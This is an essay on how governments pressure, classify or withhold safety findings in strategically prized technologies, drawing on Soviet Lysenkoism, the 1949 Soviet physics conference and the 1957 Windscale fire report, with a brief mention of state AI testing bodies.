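# State pressure on safety findings in strategically prized technologies

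## Why governments have a stake in findings about danger

A safety finding is a conclusion, based on investigation, about how likely or how severe the harm from a technology is. Engineers produce one when they measure how hot reactor fuel gets after a pump fails, as do doctors when they count lung cancers among uranium miners. The finding may be reassuring or alarming. Governments pay for much of this work, employ many of the people who do it, and often own the machine or material being tested.

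Governments have a greater interest in these findings when the technology is strategically prized, meaning that they believe their military, economic or diplomatic power depends on it. Scholars have argued for decades over which technologies should count as strategic. *The Logic of Strategic Assets* (Ding and Dafoe, 2020) offers a rough formula that multiplies how useful a technology is, how poorly firms and separate military services would look after it on their own, and how far the gains stay with one country rather than spreading to its rivals. Aircraft engines rank high because research costs and steep learning curves hold latecomers back even when their governments help them. Basic medical research ranks lower because its benefits spread easily. The formula advises leaders on what they should treat as strategic, but pressure on scientists depends on what leaders actually believe, and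 they can be wrong. Ding and Dafoe describe consistent American missteps in picking strategic assets during the rivalry with Japan in the 1980s and 1990s.

State pressure is any use of a government's powers (money, jobs, access, secrecy, law, force) that makes one conclusion easier to reach or publish than another for reasons other than the evidence. Nobody has to lie, and the favoured conclusion may be true. The pressure can also favour alarming conclusions, for instance when the laboratory belongs to a rival.

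### What a bad result costs

Suppose a country has staked its energy policy on a new type of reactor, with twenty planned at home and four promised to an ally. Engineers at the national laboratory cut the main power to a test rig ten times, and in three of the runs the emergency pumps start too late to keep the fuel from melting.

A redesign might take two years, during which a rival can sell its own reactor. Early sellers in this industry gain a lasting lead, so the lost customers may not come back. The government also has to pay for new pumps and perhaps face claims from workers at reactors already running. It has told voters and foreign visitors that the design is the safest in the world. The ally took a political risk in buying from this supplier and may now look for another supplier of reactors, and perhaps of protection.

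American records show officials acting on such motives. In December 1994 a presidential inquiry, the Advisory Committee on Human Radiation Experiments (ACHRE), released papers from the early Cold War. Officials had often kept tests secret because they feared lawsuits, bad publicity or a halt to the tests, according to the Deseret News' *Fear of suits bad publicity fueled secrecy* (1994). A 1947 memo from the Atomic Energy Commission, which ran the American nuclear programme, called for secrecy over documents on human experiments that "might have adverse effect on public opinion or result in legal suits". Under the period's classification guidelines, officials also kept secrets to protect the government's "prestige", according to ACHRE's *Chapter 13*. Prestige also drove the space race between the United States and the Soviet Union, according to work by Barnhart cited in Hatz's *The Nuclear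 Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025).

The same government has good reason to want to know about dangers, because a meltdown would do far more damage than a delay. But the minister who announces the delay faces the consequences immediately, while any accident may happen under a successor. ACHRE saw a similar temptation in secrecy, whose benefits can be immediate while the harm comes later.

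### From the question to the decision

The government can intervene at each of the seven steps the pump result has to pass through before it changes anything: the choice of question, funding, access to material, analysis, review, publication and use in a decision.

A ministry can influence a safety finding by choosing what gets tested. If the energy ministry orders tests of the pumps only with the main power on, nobody learns what happens when the power fails. The ministry can also approve the right tests but fund too few of them. Suppose the true failure rate is three in ten and the ministry pays for two runs when the engineers wanted ten. About half the time (0.7 × 0.7 = 0.49), both runs will succeed and the laboratory will truthfully report that it saw no failures. The engineers also need real pumps and the manufacturer's drawings, and the ministry can send them a hand-picked pump or withhold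 the drawings as secret.

Once the data exist, a supervisor can tell the team to throw out the three failures as instrument faults, or to report the average starting time over all ten runs, which hides the late starts. The ministry can choose reviewers from the bureau that designed the reactor. It can classify the report, delay it until the ally has signed, or publish a summary that mentions only the seven successes. Even an accurate, published report may have no effect if officials leave it out of the licensing board's file or order the board to approve the reactor by a fixed date.

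Governments leave less evidence when they intervene early in the research process. If a ministry never orders a test, there is no report to leak, whereas people who have read a suppressed report remember it. Early interventions are therefore harder for outsiders to count. Webb and Kurtz (2018) describe the Silencing Science Tracker, an online list of government actions against science in the United States. It sorts them into six categories, including censorship, self-censorship, budget cuts and personnel changes. These categories describe methods of interference, most of which can be used at several stages. For example, a budget cut can prevent the pump test or punish the team afterwards. A US government task force on scientific integrity proposed good practices for every stage, from collecting data to applying the results, according to the American Institute of Physics (AIP) policy news.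 One was that agencies disclose their study plans early. Outsiders who know that a pump test is under way can ask what happened to the result.

### Pressure and ordinary government

Much of what governments do to research is legitimate, even when it disappoints the researchers. They set priorities because money is limited, deciding, for example, whether to study reactor pumps or earthquakes first. They criticise weak work. If a pump fails in three of ten test runs, its true failure rate could be anywhere from about 7 to 65 per cent, so a ministry might ask for fifty more runs, as a careful reviewer would. Governments also decide policy against scientific advice. A minister may accept that the pumps fail and still open the reactor, judging that a winter without electricity would kill more people.

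British rules limit that last freedom. Under the UK government's *Principles of scientific advice to government* (2010), ministers may weigh science against other considerations, but they should not prejudge advice, or criticise or reject it before it is published. When they depart from it, they should publicly explain why and represent the evidence accurately. The government issued the principles after sacking David Nutt, a drugs adviser, in 2009. Corbyn (2010) reported in *Don’t undermine mutual trust, scientific advisers told* that the government dropped a draft line that would have had ministers and advisers "work together to reach a shared position". The principles cover independent advisers but not scientists employed by the government, so engineers at a national laboratory would have to rely on other codes for protection.

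In any field, it helps to distinguish state pressure from these ordinary acts by asking whether the government would have acted the same way had the result been the opposite. Suppose all ten pumps had started on time. If the ministry would still have asked for fifty more runs, it was criticising the small sample. If it would have announced ten successes the next morning, its demand for more runs was pressure, even if the statistical argument was sound. When the ministry is setting priorities and no result exists yet, the question is whether it would have paid for the test had it expected good news. A decision against advice clearly counts as an ordinary act as long as the finding stays public and unaltered.

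Asking the question this way has some basis in psychology. *Considering the opposite* (Lord, Lepper and Preston, 1984) reports two experiments in which people who had to consider the opposite possibility judged evidence with less bias than people who were simply told to be fair. This supports using the question to limit bias in whoever is judging a case, but it does not prove that the answer detects misconduct by a ministry.

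Officials have sometimes stated their government's stake in findings about danger. In September 1947 Albert Holland, a medical adviser at the Atomic Energy Commission, proposed a rule for which medical papers could remain unclassified. In wording reprinted by the Advisory Committee on Human Radiation Experiments (ACHRE), he said the papers should not directly relate to process, contamination or public health hazards, and should not lead to "mass hysteria" or to claims against the Commission. Such a rule would allow the release of a report that workers were well but not of a report that they were ill.

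Few cases are clear-cut, and asking whether a government would have treated the opposite finding the same way can mislead. A ministry that classifies every reactor report treats good and bad results alike, but it still keeps pump failures from the people who live beside the plant. Unequal treatment is also sometimes justified. A report on how to disable the pumps would help a saboteur, while a report that nobody managed to disable them would not. Unequal treatment is therefore a reason to examine the government's grounds. Since nobody can rerun events with the opposite result, the evidence usually has to come from internal memos, rules that predate the finding, or how the same agency handled good news.

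### Classification

Governments can keep findings secret by classifying them, which means legally marking them as secret, with penalties for disclosure. In 1956, the American sociologist Edward Shils defined secrecy in general in much the same way, as a "compulsory withholding of knowledge" backed by the threat of punishment for anyone who discloses it. *Secrecy*, an account of the American experience, repeats his definition.

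In the United States, the main rules for classifying information come from the White House's *Executive Order 13526* (2009). Only certain officials may classify information, which must be under the government's control and fall into a listed category, such as scientific and technological matters relating to national security. The official must also be able to describe the damage that disclosure could do. Information is marked Confidential if disclosure could cause damage, Secret if it could cause serious damage, and Top Secret if it could cause exceptionally grave damage. Classification normally ends within ten years, or up to twenty-five in sensitive cases, but can last longer for a few matters such as key design concepts of weapons of mass destruction. Officials may not classify information to hide lawbreaking or error, or to prevent embarrassment.

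Nuclear secrets, which American law calls Restricted Data, have their own classification rules. *Determining if Information is RD, FRD, or TFNI*, in the Code of Federal Regulations, forbids officials to classify information in order to delay the release of anything "bearing solely on the physical environment or public or worker health and safety". If the imaginary reactor were an ordinary American power station, officials would start by presuming that the pump results are open. If its design came from a submarine, they would start by presuming that any feature civilian reactors do not share is classified, and a report that mixed such features with the safety data would not count as "solely" about safety. Under the same rules, officials also consider whether publication would improve public acceptance of a government programme, which on its face favours releasing good news over bad.

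A classified finding can still be used. ACHRE describes a report on plutonium experiments whose data underlay widespread safety procedures, but the public could not obtain it until 1971, so outsiders could not check the work. Officials can also withhold information without classifying it. Presidents have confined classification to national security since 1951, but ACHRE found that officials continued to keep secrets for public relations reasons, and that around mid-century they told researchers to keep some unclassified matters from the press. The committee also accepted that some secrecy had been merited in many cases.

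The ban on using classification to hide embarrassment is legally binding, but enforcement is slow. Anyone with authorised access may challenge a classification, and members of the public may ask for a review. The last appeal short of the president goes to an interagency panel. In *Reforming the “Court of Last Resort” for Declassification Decisions* (2026), the director of the Information Security Oversight Office, which supervises the system, reported that the panel had a backlog of more than 1,200 appeals. More than half had reached the panel because an agency missed its own deadline.

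### Four fields

Soviet genetics is the oldest of the four fields with a record detailed enough to study. From the 1930s to the 1960s, the Soviet leadership favoured the agronomist Trofim Lysenko over the country's geneticists. Lysenko rejected the theory of the gene and promised quick gains in harvests. Farming methods are an unusual strategic technology, but the state's food supply depended on them, so a finding that they would fail was also a warning that people could go hungry.

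Nuclear energy here covers both weapons and power stations, which grew out of the same state programmes. The contested findings are about reactor faults, accidents and the harm radiation does to workers and people downwind.

To develop vaccines and defend against biological attack, scientists study how dangerous viruses and bacteria spread and kill. Some experiments give an organism a new or stronger ability, and an accurate account of how they worked could help someone repeat them.

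AI testing is the newest field. A state AI testing body is a government office that examines AI models for dangerous abilities and weak safeguards. Its staff get access to a model from the developer, sometimes before the public does. They give the model tasks such as finding flaws in software or planning steps towards a biological weapon, and try to bypass its refusals. They report to the developer, other parts of government and sometimes the public. The United States has such a body in its Commerce Department (CAISI, renamed CAISSI in autumn 2026), and Britain has the AI Security Institute (UK AISI).

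Mullick (2026) reported in *Trump order sets AI security benchmarks* that President Trump signed an order in June 2026 creating classified benchmarks, or standard tests, for advanced AI models. Hiding test questions can keep developers from training models on them, but it also keeps outsiders from checking the scores. How far lessons from the older fields apply to AI is open to dispute. Hatz reviewed 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history. She records the objections that AI has uses across the economy, that private actors do much of the research, and that experts disagree about the risks. She argues that the differences can still be useful, because they may show which policies will not carry over.

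### The cases that came to light

Historians can study only the pressure that left a trace. The Silencing Science Tracker, compiled from media reports, had 96 entries when it opened in 2018, according to Scientific American's *New Climate Censorship Tracker Comes Online*. By January 2026 it had more than 700, according to the Sabin Center for Climate Change Law's *Silencing Science Tracker Revamped Amid Trump Administration’s Attacks on Science* (2026). Neither count includes scientists who gave in without a reporter finding out, or agencies that published unwelcome test results on time, which reporters seldom cover.

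How much is discovered depends on who searches. In late 1993 congressional auditors reported thirteen occasions on which the American government had secretly and deliberately released radiation into the environment. ACHRE noted that a later search by the Defense and Energy Departments found far more, though important gaps remained in the records. Buried findings are, if anything, harder to trace than releases like these.

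The historical cases therefore cannot be used to estimate how often governments suppress safety findings or how often the work is done honestly. They can show how pressure operates and which arrangements failed to stop it. They also over-represent scientists who turned out to be right, because investigators search the files for earlier warnings after a reactor accident, while no comparable search follows when a government buries a mistaken warning.

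## Official doctrine: Soviet genetics and the physics that was spared

An official doctrine is a scientific conclusion that a state declares true and enforces. Under patronage, by contrast, a state gives a favoured scientist money, posts and publicity but leaves rivals free to answer him. This can waste years of work, but the rivals' criticism remains available to anyone who doubts him. When a state enforces a doctrine, critics lose their posts and their students, and after a decade or two few people may remain who could explain what is wrong with the doctrine. Soviet biology went from patronage to official doctrine between 1929 and 1948, and historians can date most of the steps.

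### Chilled seed and a hungry country

In the 1920s the Soviet state favoured geneticists. The botanist Nikolai Vavilov, who collected seeds in about fifty countries to breed better crops, had some 400 research stations and 20,000 workers under him when the British geneticist William Bateson visited in 1925, according to *Human genetics in troubled times and places*. In 1929 Vavilov became the first president of the Lenin All-Union Academy of Agricultural Sciences, which the government had set up to lead farming research.

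Lysenko came from a Ukrainian peasant family and in the late 1920s worked at an outlying station in Azerbaijan, where he studied how temperature affects crops. Farmers sow winter wheat in autumn because it needs a spell of cold to flower, but a hard winter can kill it. Lysenko proposed moistening and chilling the seed, then sowing it in spring, so that it would miss the frost and still ripen. He called this vernalization. The effect is real, and plant physiologists still use the word. Borinskaya, Ermolaev and Kolchinsky (2019), in *Lysenkoism Against Genetics*, point out that American, Russian and German researchers had studied it long before him and had not seen it raise yields.

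In November 1929 four senior plant scientists wrote in a farming newspaper that vernalization was promising but needed thorough testing before wide use. The authorities ordered its immediate use in 1931. By 1935 vernalization had proved very laborious and sometimes harmful, because treated seed germinated less well. A few seasons of trial plots might have shown this. Lysenko blamed the failures on enemies, an explanation that appealed to Stalin. As a result, a bad harvest could be blamed on Lysenko's critics but not on his method.

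Soviet farming was by then in crisis. Stalin had forced the peasants into collective farms, officials had seized their grain, and about 6 million people died in the famine of 1932–33, which vernalization did not cause. Hunger made officials impatient with slow science. The geneticists promised new crop varieties in four to five years, while Lysenko, who rejected statistics altogether, promised them in two to three. He soon reported successes that standard trials did not confirm.

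After the famine, the agriculture minister asked Vavilov to give Lysenko every assistance, and Vavilov did so in good faith. The historian Nils Roll-Hansen thinks Vavilov also had scientific reasons. Chilling seed lets a breeder make plants from different climates flower at the same time so they can be crossed. Roll-Hansen (2013) argues that Vavilov praised Lysenko's plant physiology, not his genetics, and hoped that proper experiments would in time convince even the politicians.

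Lysenko's rejection of the gene came later. He and the philosopher Isaak Prezent built a general theory that plants pass on changes caused by their surroundings. According to this theory, chilling could permanently turn winter wheat into spring wheat. Lysenko called it Michurinist biology, after a popular fruit breeder who had died in 1935 and whose main ideas had little to do with it.

### Debate under terror

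Lysenko's opponents could still answer him in the late 1930s. *The Lysenko Controversy as a Global Phenomenon, Volume 1* (DeJong-Lambert and Krementsov, 2017) describes a week-long debate at the agricultural academy in December 1936, which the geneticists had sought. They criticised his experiments in detail, and afterwards the academy set aside considerable funds for more genetics research. In October 1939, after geneticists had written to the party leadership, party philosophers presided over a second week-long debate. Officials rebuked Lysenko for using his administrative powers against opponents but endorsed his complaint that genetics was impractical.

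Between the two debates, the state killed many of the people who might have taken part. It shot 12 of the agricultural academy's 52 full members on false charges in 1936–38. They included the academy's president and two other senior figures, shot soon after Lysenko complained at a meeting in April 1937 that the academy's leaders gave him too little support. The Great Purge struck every part of Soviet life, so historians cannot attribute each of these deaths to a view about heredity, and nobody has an exact count of the geneticists among the victims. Lysenko became president of the academy in 1938.

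Vavilov's case is better documented. In June 1939 Prezent and Lysenko complained to the prime minister, Viacheslav Molotov, that Vavilov's public remarks were anti-Soviet and that he was trying to give the impression of "science being persecuted in our country". According to Borinskaya and colleagues, the complaint led to his arrest in 1940. He starved to death in prison in early 1943. Lysenko took over his Institute of Genetics. At the plant institute Vavilov had also led, at least ten leading researchers were shot or died in prison, and the new director dismissed more than 26 others.

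Yet schools and universities kept teaching genetics, and biologists kept criticising Lysenko in print, until 1948. Before then, the state had gone well beyond patronage and was destroying one side of a scientific dispute, but it had not declared which side was right.

### The summer of 1948

After the war the geneticists seemed to be recovering. Biologists of many specialties wrote to the party's Central Committee about Lysenko's intolerance of criticism. In 1945 the plant geneticist Anton Zhebrak asked British and American colleagues to open a "second front" against him, and their hostile reviews impressed Soviet officials for a time. Once the Cold War began, support from foreign colleagues became a liability for the geneticists.

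There was also another famine to explain, which killed about 2 million people. In late 1946 Stalin personally gave Lysenko 200 grams of seed from a wheat with branching ears. Lysenko knew that earlier attempts to grow such wheat as a crop had failed, but he promised Stalin 15,000 kilograms per hectare. At the time, ordinary fields yielded 700 to 800 kilograms per hectare, and 2,000 in exceptionally good conditions.

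On 27 October 1947 Lysenko wrote to Stalin about this wheat and asked for administrative measures against the geneticists, saying their theory served eugenics and racism in the West. Stalin replied four days later that Michurin's concept was the only scientific one in biology. For months this opinion did not become doctrine, because few people knew of it and nobody had to obey it. In April 1948 Yuri Zhdanov, who headed the party's science section, told a gathering of party officials that Lysenko was suppressing other approaches. Lysenko protested to Stalin and offered to resign his presidency, but Zhdanov was the one who had to write a letter of repentance, as Siegelbaum recounts in *Lysenkoism in Biology*.

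The agricultural academy met in Moscow from 31 July to 7 August 1948, with about 700 people present. Stalin had read and edited Lysenko's opening speech. Of the 56 speakers who followed, eight defended genetics or at least the freedom to discuss it. One of them reminded the meeting that farmers had sown millions of hectares with wheat and rye bred by geneticists. In his closing statement, Lysenko revealed that the Central Committee had examined and approved his report. Three of the eight recanted on the spot, and others later. Only the geneticist Joseph Rapoport refused to admit any mistake. The party expelled him, and he could not return to science for about ten years.

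Within two days, the party's Secretariat began replacing the heads of leading colleges. On 23 August the minister of higher education, Sergei Kaftanov, ordered the dismissal of everyone who had "actively fought against Michurinists". Officials withdrew and destroyed textbooks, and laboratories lost the mutant strains on which years of experiments depended. Vladimir Strunnikov, who later led an official commission on the history of Soviet genetics, counted 127 teachers dismissed in the autumn of 1948 alone, 66 of them professors. He put the total who lost a job, a rank or a leading position at several thousand. Borinskaya and colleagues give no breakdown of that total. They also name three scientists who killed themselves.

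The ban was harsh but not complete. Pavel Luk'ianenko, a student of Vavilov's, had used genetics to breed a high-yielding wheat that resisted rust disease. He told the August session that his work rested on Michurinist biology, and he continued breeding. Sergei Vavilov, the late botanist's brother, was a physicist and president of the USSR Academy of Sciences, the country's senior scientific body. He publicly declared Lysenko correct but wrote in his diary that everything was "so sad and shameful". In return for this public support, the authorities let him run the purge in his own academy, which lost fewer people than the universities did.

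### How genetics came back

Stalin did learn of Lysenko's failures. In 1952 he allowed a botanical journal to publish an attack on part of Lysenko's theory, and Lysenko's fall seemed close. But Stalin died the next year, and Lysenko won over Nikita Khrushchev with new promises of bigger harvests.

In 1955 more than 300 scientists signed a letter asking the party leadership to end Lysenko's domination of biology. The signatories included the physicists Lev Landau and Igor Tamm as well as leaders of the nuclear and space programmes. Lysenko lost the presidency of the agricultural academy but remained Khrushchev's adviser, and criticising him was still unsafe. In 1956 and 1957 the Academy of Sciences set up genetics laboratories inside its physics institutes, where researchers whom the state needed for its weapons protected a field it had banned.

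Genetics returned fully to teaching and research only after the party removed Khrushchev in October 1964. By then the Soviet Union had gone sixteen years without training geneticists normally. Lysenko's followers continued to run farming colleges, and the deputy minister who had chaired the August session led the agricultural academy until 1978.

### The physics conference of 1949

Relativity and quantum mechanics were open to the same kind of attack. Soviet philosophers held that matter exists independently of any mind, and called the contrary view idealism. Some of them found idealism in Einstein's account of space and time, and in the Danish physicist Niels Bohr's claim that what an experimenter can say about a particle depends on how he measures it.

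The historian Alexei Kojevnikov gives the most detailed account of what followed, based on party and academy archives. In November 1948 Kaftanov's ministry drafted a letter asking the party to allow a national conference on idealism in physics teaching. Sergei Vavilov co-signed it and added his academy to the plan, apparently to keep opponents from settling the result without him, as Lysenko had done. The party's Secretariat approved the conference for 21–26 March 1949. Over three months an organising committee held forty-one sessions, at which speakers rehearsed their attacks and confessed their own errors. By mid-March the committee had printed invitations for about 600 people, drafted the conference's resolution and sent the papers to the Central Committee for final approval.

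Kojevnikov argues in *President of Stalin's Academy* that the quarrel was mainly between physicists at Moscow University and better-placed rivals in the academy. The university side attended twice as often and spoke three times as much. Its members accused individuals, many of them Jewish, of idealism or of grovelling to the West, but nobody made these charges against quantum mechanics itself. The draft resolution called for new editors at the journals and more money for universities. He concludes that the conference would have rearranged the hierarchy of Soviet physics without banning a theory if it had gone ahead.

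The conference did not go ahead. Physicists have long said that Igor Kurchatov, the scientific head of the atomic bomb project, warned his political supervisor, Lavrenty Beria, that it would damage work on the bomb. In some versions, Beria asked whether the two theories should be abandoned, and Kurchatov replied that the bomb would then have to be abandoned too.

Kojevnikov found no document to support this. He also doubts it because Kurchatov had not yet shown that he could build a bomb (the first Soviet test came in August 1949), and because no official, even in private, could safely argue that correct philosophy might harm correct physics. The surviving papers show that on 2 April Kaftanov proposed a new date in May, this time without Vavilov's signature. A week later the head of party propaganda advised the Secretariat to postpone the conference, without naming a date, because the preparations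 were poor. The Secretariat agreed, and nobody revived the plan. Kojevnikov suspects that Vavilov quietly arranged this, but the evidence is also thin, consisting of the missing signature and signs that Vavilov was present. Pechenkin (2025), in *Ideological pressure on science in the Soviet Union*, says that no document explains the cancellation.

Other historians are more confident. Vizgin (1999), in *The nuclear shield in the 'thirty-year war' of physicists against ignorant criticism*, argues that physicists used the bomb project to protect themselves throughout the 1940s and 1950s and so escaped the fate of biology. Borinskaya and colleagues state that only the military value of nuclear research stopped the conference, but cite no document.

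The evidence that the bomb gave physicists influence in general is firmer. In *Notes on the discussion between I.V. Kurchatov ... and Stalin*, Kurchatov (1946) recorded Stalin's promise of all necessary help on "a Russian scale", regardless of expense. After the philosopher Aleksandr Maksimov attacked relativity in a navy newspaper in 1952, a group of prominent physicists wrote secretly to Beria. The leading philosophy journal soon carried a long reply, "On the ignorant criticism of theoretical physics", and Maksimov published little of note again. Pechenkin draws this episode from archival research. By 1952, though, the Soviet Union had tested its bomb, and the physicists could ask for more than Kurchatov could have in March 1949. The letter makes the famous conversation easier to believe but does not show that it took place.

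### Who imposed the doctrine?

The older view of the Lysenko affair is that Stalin's party forced an ideology on unwilling scientists. Valery Soyfer, a biologist who left the Soviet Union, stresses Lysenko's false claims and the political backing that protected them. Borinskaya and colleagues largely share this view but also give weight to the Cold War, the hope of miracle harvests and feuds among biologists.

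In *Stalinist Science*, the historian Krementsov describes a symbiosis between officials and researchers, with a leading geneticist working in the Central Committee's own science department. The geneticists wrote to party leaders, asked for debates and enlisted foreign allies. Like Lysenko, they claimed that their theory was the properly materialist one. They were competing with him for patrons, and he was better at winning them.

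Kojevnikov (1998) compares the scientific disputes of the late 1940s to games with fixed rules and an open result. Scholars borrowed the party's rituals of criticism and repentance for their existing quarrels, with politicians as referees. Kojevnikov also notes that biology was only one of five great ideological successes the party later claimed in scholarship. In linguistics the result was nearly the opposite. Stalin intervened in 1950 against a home-grown, anti-Western theory of language and in favour of conventional comparative linguistics. If the party had simply been enforcing an ideology, the winning theories should have had more in common.

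Roll-Hansen argues in *A lesson from Lysenkoism?* (2010) that the leaders sincerely believed Lysenko was right and that scientists abroad would come to agree with him. His best evidence is Stalin's editing of Lysenko's 1948 speech. Stalin systematically struck out the phrase "bourgeois science", as if he wanted a claim about nature that would hold in any country. Roll-Hansen blames a habit of judging theories by their economic and social success, which had weakened scientists' own judgement over two decades. He also asks why the leadership did not get better advice, though it did, at least after the war, in the many letters biologists sent to the Central Committee. Stalin had access to this criticism but preferred Lysenko, who promised twenty times the usual harvest.

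The newer accounts explain well how the quarrel reached Stalin, but his decision settled it in 1948. Until then, the geneticists had allies in the party apparatus and were gaining ground. The university physicists pressed for their own meeting on the model of the August session and had learned its vocabulary, but no ruling came from above, and Soviet physics never had an official doctrine like the one in biology. Scientists could propose such a doctrine and help police it, but they could not create one without the state.

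### What strategic need protected

A government that depends on a technology will protect the science it believes the technology rests on, even if that science is wrong. Food was a strategic need for the Soviet Union, and Lysenko appealed to the leadership because it was desperate for grain and Stalin believed that harvests depended on him. The genetics case therefore contradicts the lesson often drawn from the two cases together, that strategic need protects good science.

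Roll-Hansen points out that physics had a well-established theoretical tradition, whereas genetics was young and disputed, and that relativity and quantum mechanics had proved useful in nuclear technology. The kind of test each field faced probably mattered too. If a bomb's designers have the physics wrong, it fails in front of the officials who paid for it. A wheat yield depends on weather and soil, and the reported figure depends on the honesty of the person recording it, so a poor result can always be blamed on someone else.

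The protection was also narrow. Cosmology draws on general relativity, Einstein's theory of gravity, which bomb designers do not need. In June 1947 the party's chief ideologist, Andrei Zhdanov, accused Western cosmologists of reviving the fairy tale of a world made from nothing. No ban or purge followed, but Kragh (2012), in *The Universe, the Cold War, and Dialectical Materialism*, reports that between 1934 and 1958 Soviet scientists published no models of the whole universe like those of their Western colleagues. He attributes this largely to political pressure and to researchers avoiding the subject. Textbooks still covered the Western models, as mathematics. Chemistry fared somewhat better than cosmology. Critics did hold their conference, in 1951, against a quantum theory of how atoms bond. The theory's supporters lost part-time jobs and for a while could not publish in leading journals,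 but Pechenkin finds no great damage to research.

The physics that the bomb protected was needed to build the weapon and included no safety findings. The bomb's designers had to know how neutrons split heavy atoms, and a false answer would have left the state without a weapon. They could build it without knowing what radiation did to the workers or the workers' children. Genetics, which the state banned in 1948, was the field best placed to study inherited damage. The American geneticist Hermann Muller, who worked in Vavilov's institute in the 1930s, had discovered in the 1920s that X-rays cause mutations. Soviet universities were dismissing the people who could have taught students what that discovery meant while the country prepared its first nuclear test, and the bomb still worked. A state can suppress a finding about harm, as Soviet officials later did with faults in their reactors,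 and still get the technology it wants.

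## Withholding findings: nuclear accidents and reactor flaws

Withholding means keeping an existing finding from people who would use it. Lysenko's patrons needed biologists to deny the gene, but a government can withhold a reactor report without needing anyone to believe anything false about reactors. Its own engineers know the finding, discuss it in closed meetings and often act on it. The government keeps it from others, such as plant operators, people living nearby, voters and engineers building similar reactors elsewhere.

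Officials withhold findings when they delay the release of finished work, or when they keep a report permanently unfinished so that there is nothing to publish. An inquiry that spends three weeks interviewing witnesses is not withholding findings, provided that it passes on urgent warnings in the meantime and publishes when it is done.

The harm from withholding a finding depends on who lacked it and what they would have done with it. The motive is harder to establish, because the reason officials give in public may differ from the one in their internal documents.

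### Security or reputation

On 17 April 1947, Colonel O. G. Haywood of the US Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) sent a memo headed "Medical Experiments on Humans" to H. A. Fidler, who handled declassification. It called for secrecy where publication might upset the public or lead to lawsuits, an unusually frank statement of motive.

A government may keep a finding secret for security reasons, because an enemy could use it, or for reputational reasons, because its own citizens might think less of the government or claim compensation. The two kinds of reason lead to different cuts in the same paper. An officer worried about Soviet spies would remove how much plutonium a plant handled but could leave in what the plutonium did to a worker's bones, while an officer worried about lawsuits would remove the description of the injury.

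The notes to ACHRE's chapter on secrecy show that insurance and public relations staff reviewed medical papers before declassification, at least as late as April 1949. In February 1948 the insurance branch warned that one paper on radiation and metals "might arouse some claim consciousness" among former employees, though the branch could not predict any unjustified harm to the Commission. Insurance staff are poorly placed to judge whether a paper would help a foreign bomb programme. Fidler noted in May 1947 that his section interpreted "human experiment" so broadly that it covered routine checks on plant workers and accidental exposures.

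The committee acknowledged that some officials may have seen no difference between protecting national security and avoiding bad public opinion, because they thought bad public opinion itself endangered national security. This view had some basis, since the weapons programme needed money from Congress. But the same argument could justify classifying any finding of harm, and it is strongest for the most serious harms.

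### Windscale

Britain built two reactors, called piles, at Windscale on the Cumbrian coast to make plutonium for its first atomic bombs. Each was a large block of graphite with uranium in horizontal channels, and fans blew air through the channels and up a chimney. Neutrons knock the atoms in graphite out of place, which stores energy in the block. The operators periodically released this energy by heating the pile in a controlled way. On 8 October 1957, during one of these releases, they heated Pile 1 a second time while parts of it were still getting hotter. Fuel caught fire, and they discovered the fire two days later. Tom Tuohy, the deputy general manager, had it put out with water, knowing that this might cause an explosion.

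The main danger to the public was radioactive iodine, which falls on grass, passes into cows' milk and collects in children's thyroid glands. Officials stopped milk deliveries from 17 farms and then from a much larger area.

Sir William Penney, who led Britain's bomb design, headed the inquiry. In ten days his team of five interviewed 37 people, and on 26 October he submitted a 31-page report. He found that the second heating was the primary cause of the fire and came "too soon and too rapidly". He praised the staff's firefighting but strongly criticised technical and organisational deficiencies. The UK Atomic Energy Authority, which ran the site, wanted to publish the report in full, according to Nuclear Engineering International. The prime minister, Harold Macmillan, thought Penney had written it with "scrupulous honesty, even ruthlessness", and refused. He withheld it even from Sir Christopher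 Hinton, one of the three men who had managed the nuclear programme, who by then headed the electricity industry.

On 8 November Macmillan promised the Commons the "fullest possible information" and presented a white paper containing a "less technical version" of Penney's account (Hansard, 1957). He explained in a memorandum that the original dealt with the design and operation of a defence installation and that publishing it would not be in the national interest. A peer read this passage to the Lords on 21 November (Hansard, House of Lords, 1957).

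The private reasons were different. Papers that the government opened in January 1988 revealed that Macmillan had ordered the rewriting after warnings about public confidence in the nuclear industry (Learning on Screen, *Windscale accident papers released*, 1988). Lorna Arnold, the official nuclear historian, found his copy of the report with notes in red on every page. She told Barnaby (*No stranger to fall-out*, 1998) that Macmillan was worried about the American reaction. The United States had cut off nuclear cooperation in 1946, and Macmillan was close to restoring it. The accident could have helped Americans who opposed the deal.

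The security argument had some merit. Penney discussed whether the fire had started in a lithium-magnesium cartridge, which the pile used to make tritium for nuclear weapons. That might justify cutting several passages, but not the criticism of management. The government also did not keep the pile's engineering secret for long. On 3 July 1958 it published the final report of a committee that had evaluated the accident's technical evidence, according to Hansard (1958). Britain and the United States signed their nuclear agreement the same day.

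When the full report came out in 1988, a minister said that it contained nothing new on the causes or effects of the fire (Hansard, 1988). Nuclear Engineering International largely agrees about the causes. But the full report describes the danger far more vividly than the white paper did, with flames turning from yellow to blue while the staff considered whether water would cause an explosion and whether the whole pile might ignite. Arnold objected to how the white paper assigned blame. It attributed the accident partly to poor instruments and partly to errors of judgement by the operators, whereas she called it "an accident waiting to happen". The operators' written guidance for a tricky procedure was a memo of fewer than a hundred words. However, Macmillan's government did not invent the operators' part in the accident, since Penney had also named the second heating as the primary cause.

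People living nearby probably lost little through the secrecy, because the milk ban did not depend on the report. *Airborne Radioiodine*, a review of how radioactive iodine spreads, cites studies up to 2020 that found no significant rise in thyroid cancer among the people most exposed. A 1988 British government estimate put the eventual deaths from all cancers at about 100, too few to detect among the cancers that occur anyway. Hinton had more need of the report. Macmillan told the Commons that the accident had no bearing on the new nuclear power stations, which had a different design. But Penney had also criticised unclear responsibilities within the organisation, which a better reactor would not fix. Members of the US Congress might also have wanted to read the report before agreeing to share nuclear secrets with Britain.

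In 1986 the Labour MP Tam Dalyell defended Macmillan on grounds other than security. He thought candour might have ended British nuclear power in its infancy and kept dangerous coal mines open, and he had been to too many miners' funerals to be sentimental about mining. Macmillan had told Parliament about the fire, so Dalyell was wrong that he had hidden it. But his point about lives is serious, because public fear can also kill people if it pushes a country towards a more dangerous fuel. Still, the Atomic Energy Authority had more to lose than anyone from a collapse of confidence, and it was willing to accept the risk of candour.

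### Kyshtym

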